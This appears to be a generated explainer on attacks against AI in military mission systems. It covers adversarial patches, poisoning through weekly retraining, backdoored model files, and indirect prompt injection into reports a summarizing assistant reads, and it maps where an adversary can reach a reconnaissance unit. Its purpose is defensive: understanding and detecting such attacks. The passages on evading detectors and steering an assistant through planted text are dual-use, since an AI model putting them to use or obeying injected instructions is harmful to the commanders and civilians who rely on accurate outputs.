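# Attacks on AI systems deployed in operational missions, and how to detect them

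## What deployment-stage attacks are and which systems they strike

A deployment-stage attack targets an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already in use, rather than a model still in its initial training. An attacker may paint a vehicle so that a drone's vision software misses it, send false signals to a navigation receiver, hide instructions in a document that a chatbot will summarize, or copy a model by sending it enough queries. Unlike older forms of sabotage, these attacks exploit a model that learned its behavior from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a model can give a badly wrong answer even when the hardware and surrounding code work as designed.

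The stakes are highest in mission systems, meaning vehicles, sensor networks and decision tools that people use in real operations and in which at least one critical part depends on AI. This definition follows *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

### Systems in use in late 2026

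The usual AI component on a drone is an object detector, a model that identifies and locates objects in camera images. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 meters of flight, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Russia fields comparable drones. According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), such drones are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed, though nobody has reliable counts. In a July 2026 strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Russian operators chose a gas station as the target area and the software picked the aim point.

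Radio jamming is one reason for handing these tasks to software. Salon describes a Ukrainian drone that finished its attack on a probable tank in November 2025 after losing the link to its operator. Some Russian V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered late that year no longer carried the communications equipment an operator would need. Such drones have no control link to jam, so an opponent has more reason to attack their sensors and models. Autonomous ground vehicles offer more sensors to attack. DARPA expects its test vehicle to combine optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

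Decision-support systems work further from the fighting. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, officials use it to process about 6 million pages of text a day. People can check only a small fraction of that input.

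Language-model assistants have spread even further. By September, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, had reached 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day after that report, Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*), which is inconsistent with the total of 1.7 million. Staff had also built 100,000 agents on the platform, programs in which a language model carries out tasks through other software. Staff use the platform mostly for paperwork; ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration. But officials plan to bring the models to secret and top-secret networks too.

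Civilian operators rely on trained models for less visible jobs, such as screening network traffic for malware or checking a face against an identity document. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites the face-recognition service ID.me, which several state workforce agencies used to verify identities. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or deepfakes.

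A fictional reconnaissance unit combines these systems. Its drones carry an onboard object detector and satellite navigation. They send footage to a server, which retrains the detector every week and loads the new version onto the aircraft, in a cycle called the retraining loop. At headquarters, a language-model assistant summarizes incoming reports for the commander. The unit's parts have real counterparts. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that a company called Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a "Spot Report Agent" that cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

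### How NIST classifies the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a set of examples. In the deployment stage, the trained model processes new data. They place poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, in the training stage. They place evasion, which changes an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, in the deployment stage, along with attacks that extract information from the model.

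The distinction between training-stage and deployment-stage attacks is less clear for the reconnaissance unit. Its detector is retrained every week on footage of ground where the enemy can arrange what the cameras see, so poisoned data can reach the model months after it entered service. For the unit's defenders, poisoning through retraining is therefore a deployment-stage attack, even though textbooks place it in the training stage.

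An attacker may aim to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Attacks on availability keep users from getting timely answers, for instance with inputs that force the model into far more computation than usual. Attacks on integrity make the model produce wrong answers that suit the attacker, as when a detector misses a missile launcher or an assistant leaves a warning out of its summary. Privacy in this field covers all secrets, including the training images and the model itself, which an attacker may reconstruct from its answers to many queries (model extraction). For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where a user gets around the owner's limits on the model's output. In a mission system, a loss of integrity is probably the most serious, because a commander notices a missing answer sooner than a plausible wrong one.

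An attacker's capability is what they can access or control. For models that classify or detect, the taxonomy lists the training data, its labels, the model's weights, the source code, the inputs at deployment, and the ability to send queries. The enemy of a reconnaissance unit can control part of the input without breaking into any system, because the input is whatever is under the drone. Similarly, an attacker can control part of a language model's input through resources the model reads while it works, such as documents or web pages.

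Attackers are classified by how much they know about a system and what access they have to it. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals but may be able to query it and see the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) also mentions a hidden-box level without defining it, which presumably means the attacker cannot even query the model. An enemy watching a unit's drones from a treeline starts at this level, but could quickly learn more by recovering a crashed drone, which may have the detector's weights on board.

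### How an attacker fools a trained model

During training, the algorithm shows the model an example, measures how wrong the answer is with a number called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a great many times. Evasion uses the same mathematics with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the input in the direction that raises the loss. In symbols, the attacker looks for

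$$\max_{d \in D} \; L\big(f(x+d),\, y\big)$$

The original input is $x$, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel brightnesses. The attacker adds a change $d$, with one number per pixel, to produce the altered photograph $x+d$. The trained model is $f$, and its answer is $f(x+d)$. The correct answer is $y$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. $D$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and "max" means choosing the one that makes the loss largest. An attacker who wants a particular mistake, such as labeling a tank "farm truck", replaces $y$ with that label and minimizes the loss instead.

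The choice of $D$ determines what kind of change an attacker can make. In one version, no pixel may shift by more than a tiny amount, and a person comparing the two photographs sees no difference. In the other, pixels inside one region can take any value while the rest stay the same. The result is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that someone can print or paint. The patch matters more for the reconnaissance unit because an enemy on the ground cannot edit the drone's image file but can lay a printed sheet in the field of view.

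Tiny changes to an image may fool a model because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.01. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by one brightness step mostly cancels out and shifts the score by about 3. If an attacker instead moves each pixel one step in the direction of its weight, the effects all add up and the score shifts by 1,000. Real networks are not simple sums, but for small changes to the input they often behave enough like one for the comparison to hold. The difference between random and chosen changes explains why a detector that copes well with dust and sensor noise may still fail against a computed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the attacks' success, which is that image models rely on features that do not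 match what people see.

Finding the right direction is easiest with white-box access, because the attacker can calculate it from the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can estimate it from the model's answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and compute the attack on that, since such attacks often transfer to other models. Some versions of this method need no queries to the target. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. A designer also cannot prove that a model is safe from these attacks, because the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on.

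Language models can be attacked without any calculation of this sort. They receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a report or web page that the model will later read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Anyone who can get a message into the reconnaissance unit's incoming reports therefore has a chance to influence the summary that the commander reads.

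Evasion attacks began with digital files and later spread to physical objects. Researchers were defeating simple spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute such attacks from a model's gradients, which give the direction in which the loss rises. A well-known picture from that work, reproduced in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), shows a school bus that a network labeled "ostrich" after the researchers added faint noise. Those researchers edited pixels directly. Later researchers printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier. Object detectors came next and were harder to fool, because a detector examines many overlapping boxes at different scales and the pattern has to work in all of them. A physical pattern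 must also keep working as distance, angle and light change, so its designers raise the average loss over many simulated views of the object, whereas earlier attacks needed only one picture.

It is less clear how far this carries over to a battlefield. DARPA warns that most demonstrations took place in controlled settings, with clean control of the input and full access to the model, and treats their success rates as an upper bound. Nathaniel Bastian, who managed the agency's program, went further in March 2025, stating in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) that adversarial AI attacks had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings. Vassilev and colleagues, writing in the same month, do list real-world evasion, but much of it is cruder than the formula suggests. Among 4,600 web pages for which a commercial phishing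 detector gave uncertain results, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing an optimized pattern. A defender who prepares only for optimized patterns would miss these attacks.

### Attack vector and attack effect

Not every attack on a system that contains AI is an attack on the AI. DARPA separates the two by distinguishing the attack vector, the method by which an attack reaches its target, from the attack effect, the impact it has there. An AI attack effect is one that lets the adversary manipulate the AI system's output and so degrade or stop its operation. The vector may be a physical object, a radio signal, a computer intrusion or a crafted input. Bastian sets the two against each other in a grid, with AI on one side and cyber or electronic warfare on the other, which gives four combinations. Applied to the reconnaissance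 unit, they look like this:

| Vector | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or electronic | Cyber or electronic | A jammer drowns out the control link and the operator loses contact with the drone. |
| AI | Cyber or electronic | The enemy uses an AI tool to find a flaw in the ground station's software, then shuts the station down. |
| Cyber or electronic | AI | An intruder on the server alters the training footage, and next week's detector overlooks trucks. |
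| AI | AI | A computed patch on a truck's roof makes the detector pass over it. |

Only the last two produce an AI attack effect. The same outcome may or may not count as one, depending on what the attacker changes. If an intruder makes a vehicle swerve, DARPA counts it as an attack on the AI when the intruder alters the model's weights or sensor input, but not when the intruder takes over the steering directly. Spoofing, which means sending a sensor false signals that it accepts as real, can belong to either category. False satellite signals that mislead a conventional autopilot are ordinary electronic warfare, but if the same false position feeds a model that plans the route, the model's output goes wrong and this counts as an AI attack effect.

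The two kinds of effect leave different traces. An operator sees a dead control link at once, and an intrusion may show up in the server's logs. A patch on a truck's roof leaves the link working and the software unmodified, and the only sign of trouble is that the truck is missing from the list of detections. Ordinary security work still matters a great deal, however. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that intruders now break in to manipulate what an AI system outputs, for instance by slowing it down or flooding its users with false alarms. They also judge that an attacker who already has access to the network will often find this more practical than computing an adversarial input. Bastian marks eight places where such an attacker could strike, between the terrain in front of the sensors and the model in service.

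## Mapping where the operating environment lets an adversary in

An exposure map lists the places where an adversary can influence a system. For each place, it notes who can reach it, what they would need and what the defenders would notice. The simplest way to draw the map is to follow the data. In the reconnaissance unit, the path runs from the ground below the drone through the camera, the radio link and the server, then back to the aircraft and on to headquarters.

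At each step, the defender asks who could change what passes through. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), written for testers who attack systems with the owner's permission, recommends listing two types of entry point. The first type is familiar from ordinary computer security and includes accounts, databases and the software that distributes updates. The second type matters because a model reads it, and includes images, sensor readings, documents and training examples. Different adversaries can reach different entry points. A supplier can alter a dataset or a software library, while a soldier in a field can alter objects, signs and lighting. The map should also include indirect routes, which an enemy facing the reconnaissance unit will mostly use. On these routes, the attacker leaves something for the model to pick up later and never touches the model itself.

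The retraining loop also belongs on the map, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) includes it in its general diagram of an AI system. A painted truck goes on the unit's map twice because it can fool today's detector and then appear in the footage used to train next week's detector.

### The eight points of attack in DARPA's example pipeline

Bastian's diagram starts outside the system, with the environment that supplies the training data. If the enemy keeps its launchers under farm canopies and the people who label the unit's footage mistake them for barns, the next detector trained on that footage will learn the same mistake.

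An adversary can also attack the sensors. A strong light can blind the camera, and a transmitter can feed the satellite receiver a false position. The detector can still identify a truck correctly, but the false position puts the truck in the wrong place on the commander's map. If the drone stamps its footage with that position, the error also goes into the archive.

The data travels from the sensors to the store, in the unit's case by radio. Encryption and authentication make it hard for an attacker to replace footage on the way, but a jammer can still stop it from arriving. If the enemy jams hardest around its most valuable sites, the store receives the least footage from those places, and the retrained detector has fewer examples of what is there.

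An attacker who gets into the database can change the stored images or only their labels. Altered labels are harder to spot because the images still look normal to someone scrolling through them. The attacker could get access through an ordinary computer intrusion or by working for whoever labels the images.

The model is a file that is handed over several times. Bastian's diagram shows training, evaluation, packaging, a "model market" and then a sender and a receiver that pass the model to the machine that runs it. Anyone with access at one of these handovers could replace the model with a doctored detector. The most troublesome kind contains a backdoor, which is hidden behavior triggered only by a particular sign, so the detector can pass all its usual tests.

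The feed to the running model is the stream of images the detector is currently processing. On the unit's drones this stream stays inside the airframe, so an attacker needs malicious software on board or access to the hardware. If the unit also ran a detector on the server, that detector's feed would cross the radio link, where a jammer could reach it. Degrading the feed affects detections immediately, while corrupted stored footage has no effect until it is used to train next week's model.

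An adversary can also probe the model to learn how it works or to recreate its training data. Someone at headquarters could do this by submitting pictures to the server. The enemy has no account on the server, but can put objects under a drone's flight path and watch how the drone responds. Recreated training images would show the enemy which sites the unit has photographed.

The last entry point is again the scene, where an adversary adds a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch. The two may look alike from the air, but a patch exploits a model that nobody has tampered with, while a trigger works only if someone has already planted the matching backdoor through the training data or the model file. A defender who finds an odd mark on a roof should therefore also check the server for tampering.

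An enemy with no access to the unit's computers can still reach the training environment, the sensors, the radio link and the scene, and can probe the system by watching it. Only attacks on the database, the model file and the onboard feed require breaking in, recruiting an insider or handling the hardware. According to Bastian, most earlier academic work ignored physically realizable attacks and the pipeline as a whole. His own diagram omits the reports that the unit's assistant reads, because his program concentrates on models that classify or detect. It also omits the people who act on the output.

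### What a mission adds to the exposure

The reconnaissance unit flies over ground that its enemy holds, so the enemy decides much of what the cameras see, whereas the owner of an office system usually controls the building, the hardware and the network. As Ukrainian drones began hunting supply trucks up to 200 kilometers behind the front, Russian forces painted some of the trucks with vivid stripes, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that such trucks no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) notes, however, that the paint is useless against thermal cameras and makes a truck far more conspicuous to a human pilot.

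Adversaries can use the same control over the scene to place decoys. On December 2, 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near much better hidden real ones. A detector that marks a dummy as a launcher is working as trained, but the detection draws attention away from the real weapons. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports fake firing positions with mannequins and mock machine guns along supply roads, though there is no reliable data on whether they work.

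The enemy can also watch how the system reacts. Someone probing an office system has to send it queries, which the owner can count and limit, but someone on the ground can see whether a drone turns, circles or attacks without leaving a record in the system's logs. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense innovation program, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. A truck with swirling black-and-white paint appeared soon after the first striped ones, which is consistent with an enemy learning from results but doesn't prove it. Outsiders may be watching too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that Chinese firms tracked the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford on its way to the Middle East.

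An enemy can get hold of equipment that an office would keep behind a locked door. The V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered are one example, and a crashed drone from the reconnaissance unit would be another. Parts can also disappear far from the front. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* cites a Politico report that parts of an F-35 fighter, including a stealth cockpit canopy, left Australia for repair in the United States but went to Hong Kong and are now missing. Those were not AI components, but a drone's computer may travel through a similar repair chain.

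Finally, the enemy can cut the links that a central security team relies on. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write in *Software-Defined Defence* that jamming, terrain or satellite orbits can sever a connection for seconds to hours, and that some common protocols then fail without warning. They also describe centralized network management as a single point of failure. While a drone is in a jammed area, the unit's engineers cannot send it a fix for a weakness in its detector or receive its alarms. Satellite internet is also at risk. In November 2026, UNN reported a Ukrainian strike on a Russian station for jamming Starlink. A drone that needs no link avoids the jamming, but its owners still cannot monitor it. In a drone exercise that Bastian planned, the attackers both remove human control by electronic warfare and mislead the AI through its sensors.

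### Suppliers, allies and people under time pressure

The unit is partly exposed through networks it does not run. A typical defense software system can contain thousands of components from several vendors, according to Sofia and colleagues, and a flaw in any of them may reach the drone or the server. For the Atlantic Council study *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) asked experts what an adversary would most likely do against military AI. They named blinding surveillance sensors, spreading misinformation that does not fit the patterns an algorithm knows, damaging undersea cables, and spying in suppliers' private laboratories. The unit can do very little about the cables or the laboratories.

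The study ranks computing power as the least vulnerable part of military AI, which already looks doubtful. In March 2026, the month the study appeared, Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that mainly served civilian sectors such as banking and healthcare, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), on strikes against Amazon's cloud service AWS, warns that military and civilian functions are becoming more entwined in shared cloud systems. A missile strike on a data center is ordinary sabotage and doesn't change the model's answers. But if the unit retrains its detector on rented servers, it should know how long it can manage without them.

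Kunertova ranks people first among vulnerable components, ahead of data and algorithms. An adversary can deceive them directly, and under time pressure they are more likely to rely on a compromised output without knowing where it came from. Training may not keep up with the volume either. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the retired general Jack Shanahan, an early leader of the Pentagon's Maven project, described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades and said he could barely find people for such jobs as early as 2017. In the reconnaissance unit, an officer with ten minutes to approve a summary will probably not open the forty reports behind it.

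### Decision-support systems that mix their sources

Decision-support systems work better with more data, so their owners add commercial and open sources to secret ones. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that such a system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it holds more data. Each new source lets more people feed data into the system, and once the software has merged the sources, the analyst may see only its conclusion.

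Ordinary security checks do not solve this, because a fabricated poll on a perfectly secured server passes all of them. As Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force intelligence leader, said in SC Media's *The Flip*, "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true." She also cited a count by Cyabra, a firm she advises, of 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran.

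The argument's best-known example is an error that no attacker caused. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays a CNN investigation, the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the boarding. The case shows that a false conclusion can come close to triggering military action once it looks like any other report, but it doesn't show that an enemy can cause such an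 error on purpose.

There is little evidence of deliberate corruption inside military systems. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes the United States as particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets, but this is a judgment about exposure, not a report of an attack. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoned models in its own systems, although civilian researchers have found adversarial content in the training data of widely used models.

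The argument also treats all additional data alike. A thermal camera adds data but makes the reconnaissance unit less exposed, because a striped truck still looks hot. Open sources can also be worth their risk. After an explosion in Kabul in 2014, O'Brien used a Twitter feed to find the vehicle and the intersection while official channels still had nothing. Secrecy alone does not make a source safe. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk because Russian forces were listening. A Russian decision-support system would have received that call as signals intelligence. The unit should therefore worry more about who can write to each source, and whether the summary still shows which source a claim came from, than about how much data its assistant takes in.

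### Whether military AI creates new kinds of vulnerability

Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that interference with its data, models or computers does more damage once commanders depend on it to see, decide and act. She bases this on documents, expert interviews and a closed workshop, and did not test actual systems. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise predicts that the consequences of interference will grow as militaries rely more on AI.

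The part about consequences seems right, since the ship incident would have mattered much less if the chatbot's answer had stayed on the analyst's screen. The claim that nothing is new in kind also fairly describes what adversaries do, because armies used dummies, false signals and spies long before computers, but it is less useful as advice to a defender. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) treat AI testing as a branch of cyber testing, yet they warn that AI has new failure modes and often contains bugs that nobody can patch. A detector that misses striped trucks has no faulty lines of code for an engineer to correct, as ordinary software usually does. Humphreys expects retraining to take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the enemy can change the paint.

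Poisoning does not fit the cyber comparison well either. Classic cyber operations usually require access to protected systems, but Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) points out that poisoned data can arrive through routine work such as collecting public datasets or reusing shared models. In the scenario Kunertova considers most plausible, armies manage the risks with disciplined cyber hygiene and resilient power supplies. Those measures would protect the reconnaissance unit's database, model file and part of its radio link, but would do little about staged training scenes, patches or an enemy watching from a treeline.

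### The exposure map of the reconnaissance unit

The table adds the assistant, outside suppliers and people to Bastian's eight points. Its last column applies to a unit that keeps ordinary server logs and has someone review a sample of the detections, but has no automatic monitoring of the detector.

| Point of attack | Who can reach it | What they need | What the unit would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
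| 1. Environment that supplies training data | Anyone on the ground that the drones film | Time, and a guess at which footage the server keeps | Little at first; later, repeated misses of one kind of object |
| 2. Camera and satellite receiver | Enemy troops within sight or radio range | A light source or a transmitter | Washed-out images, or positions that disagree with the terrain |
| 3. Radio link to the server | Enemy electronic-warfare units | A jammer; to replace footage, also the link's keys | Gaps in the footage; nothing if forged footage carries valid keys |
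| 4. Stored footage and labels | Intruders, staff, labeling contractors | An account that can edit the data | An unusual login or edit, if someone reads the logs |
| 5. Detector file | Intruders, suppliers, anyone who handles updates | Access to training, packaging or delivery | A file that differs from the approved copy; nothing if the tampering came before approval |
| 6. Feed to the running detector | Anyone who has handled the drone or its software | Physical access or malicious software | Missing frames, or fewer detections than usual |
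| 7. Probing the detector | Headquarters users, enemy observers, whoever finds a crashed drone | Permission to submit images, a clear view of the drone, or the drone itself | Many queries in the log; nothing if the enemy only watches |
| 8. Patch or trigger in the scene | Enemy troops on the ground | A pattern that works; for a trigger, also earlier tampering | A vehicle that a person can see and the detector missed |
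| Reports read by the assistant | Anyone whose text reaches headquarters, including allies and the public | A way to get a message into the reports | A summary that disagrees with the originals, if someone reads both |
| Suppliers and rented servers | Foreign intelligence services, missile units | Access to a supplier, or a weapon within range | An outage at once; spying perhaps never |
| Operators and the commander | Anyone who can deceive or hurry them | A believable message, or a fast-moving situation | Approvals that come too quickly for anyone to have checked the source |

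## Judging which attacks an adversary could carry out in the field

The exposure map shows where an enemy could reach the reconnaissance unit's systems. The unit cannot guard all of these points equally well, so it also needs to judge which ones the enemy is likely to use. For each attack, it can estimate what the attacker must know about the model, what they must build, where they must place it and how long it must keep working. The unit should then consider whether an easier method would give the attacker the same result.

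An enemy who wants to hide a truck from the unit's detector could use a computed patch or a camouflage net. The patch requires some knowledge of the detector, an engineer, a large printer and a clear surface facing the camera. The net requires none of these and also hides the truck from people. The patch makes sense only where a net won't work, for instance when the truck has to keep moving.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, suggest also asking whether an attack depends on a larger security failure. An intruder who can edit images on the unit's server can usually delete them too. Securing the server would stop both, so the unit would not need a special defense against altered pixels.

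### RAND's experiments on hiding from AI

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a US research organization, tried to estimate some of these costs in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. In their scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with optical cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI systems screen the data, and people check whatever the systems flag. The enemy cannot get into the US network, so it has to change physical objects or its own transmissions.

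To measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as cars and ships. The network classified 73% of clean pictures correctly. The researchers then simulated attackers with five levels of knowledge about the network. An attacker without the network's weights had to use a substitute model.

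| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, and even the least informed attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to little better than that. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy recovered by only two points. Secrecy hindered the attacker more by adding work, because an attacker without the training data has to collect and label their own. Zhang and colleagues advise protecting the weights and the training data first, but their results don't support putting the data ahead of the architecture.

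The experiment favored the attacker by allowing changes to every pixel, which nobody can do in the field. The researchers also suspected that a good substitute model was easy to train because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike. The results are therefore better evidence of the value of secrecy than of an attack's chance of success in the field.

Two defenses tested on the same classifier both had drawbacks. One was to train three separate models, each on a third of the data, and keep two in reserve in case the enemy stole the first. These models scored only 10 to 12% against the least informed attacker, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The other defense, shuffling the pixels before classification, made the attacks much less effective but also cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

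The team then tested printed patches in the high desert. A photographer flew a drone at up to 400 feet over a moving Jeep, with patches on the vehicle or on the ground along its route. The team used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, and the attacker had full knowledge of all three. Digital versions of the patches had cut detection almost to zero, but the printed ones worked only below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up.

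Even when the patches worked, they did not necessarily hide the Jeep from the detectors. In the sample frames from 100 feet, the detectors marked it as two objects instead of one, which might still lead an analyst to look. The researchers give no success rate for the printed patches, so the trial shows the height at which the effect ended more clearly than its strength below that height. The detectors also did not fully suit the task, since none had a class for Jeeps and one often labeled the vehicle a building even without a patch.

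Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch meant for distant surveillance aircraft would have to be at least as large as a football field, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle. But the size needed depends on the camera. A longer lens enlarges the patch in the image along with the truck, so a high-flying aircraft with a strong zoom may capture a pattern that a wide-angle camera cannot resolve at 100 feet. Attack drones also fly toward their targets, so a pattern that is too small to make out at first may become clear as the drone gets close. The reconnaissance unit should therefore test patches at the image sizes its own cameras produce, instead of treating 100 feet as a safe height.

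### How often a patched vehicle shows up on video

If a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately.

The calculation assumes, as they state in a note, that errors are uncorrelated, so success in one frame doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. The chance of staying hidden for $n$ frames in a row is then $0.99^n$, which is about 5% for ten seconds of video and roughly one in 70 million for a minute.

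Frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, though, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The desert trial points the same way, because the effect depended on altitude, which hardly changes between frames. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each outcome, hidden or exposed, lasts for $t$ seconds before the view changes enough to produce a new one. The patch still succeeds 99% of the time. The average time $T$ between exposures and the chance $P$ of at least one exposure in a minute are

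$$T = \frac{t}{0.01}, \qquad P = 1 - 0.99^{60/t}$$

| How long each outcome lasts | Average time between exposures | Chance of an exposure within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | Almost 100% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 6% |
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 1% |

In every row, the detector detects the vehicle in an average of 18 of the minute's 1,800 frames. When errors are correlated, those frames cluster together, so a drone that passes overhead for a minute may well not detect the vehicle at all.

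Correlation helps the defender in one way, because tracking software often ignores a detection that lasts a single frame, since it may be a false alarm. If the unit's software required three consecutive detections, independent errors would produce them only about once every nine hours, whereas a one-second exposure would produce 30 in a row. RAND's figure is useful only for a tracker that can work from isolated detections, and that tracker must also handle isolated false alarms. To learn how well a patch hides a truck, the unit should measure the share of whole passes in which its system finds the truck, because the share of frames can be misleading.

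### Cheaper tricks against radar and voice recognition

The radar in the RAND study builds an image from echoes collected along the aircraft's path, and it works at night and through vegetation. An enemy can disturb it with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. When the researchers simulated small reflectors on top of vehicles in radar images, the detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. This measure runs from 0 to 100% and rewards finding an object in the right place and naming it correctly. Reflectors placed at random had no effect on the score.

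The detector scored 56% after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. Reflectors are therefore a poor way to hide a vehicle from a defender who has noticed them, and their bright spots also attract scrutiny. The team did not test larger reflectors, which might cover a whole scene, so this conclusion may not apply to them.

A transmitter can add noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image, though this requires accurate tracking of the aircraft's sensor. It may also fool human analysts, so an enemy with such a device would have no reason to limit it to subtle noise that deceives only a neural network.

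For intercepted communications, Zhang and colleagues compared a computed attack with crude changes to the sound. They used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and software that identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% with the computed attack, 75% when the recording was made quieter, 56% with added static, and 32% with a small cut in the sampling rate that listeners did not notice.

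The comparison puts the computed attack at some disadvantage, because its inventors designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words rather than to disguise a speaker. It was also much harder to distinguish from a normal recording than the crude changes. But an attacker needs full knowledge of the model to use it, and it did not survive transmission. When the team sent recordings over a real radio link, even the unaltered ones arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe.

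An enemy who wants to hide from all of these systems needs several methods at once, since a printed patch does not affect radar or radio intercepts. The defender benefits from this only if it combines the sensors well. Zhang and colleagues point to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time. They conclude that a simple majority vote among sensors may not be enough, because an unusual object can confuse several of them at once.

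### The dispute over laboratory attacks

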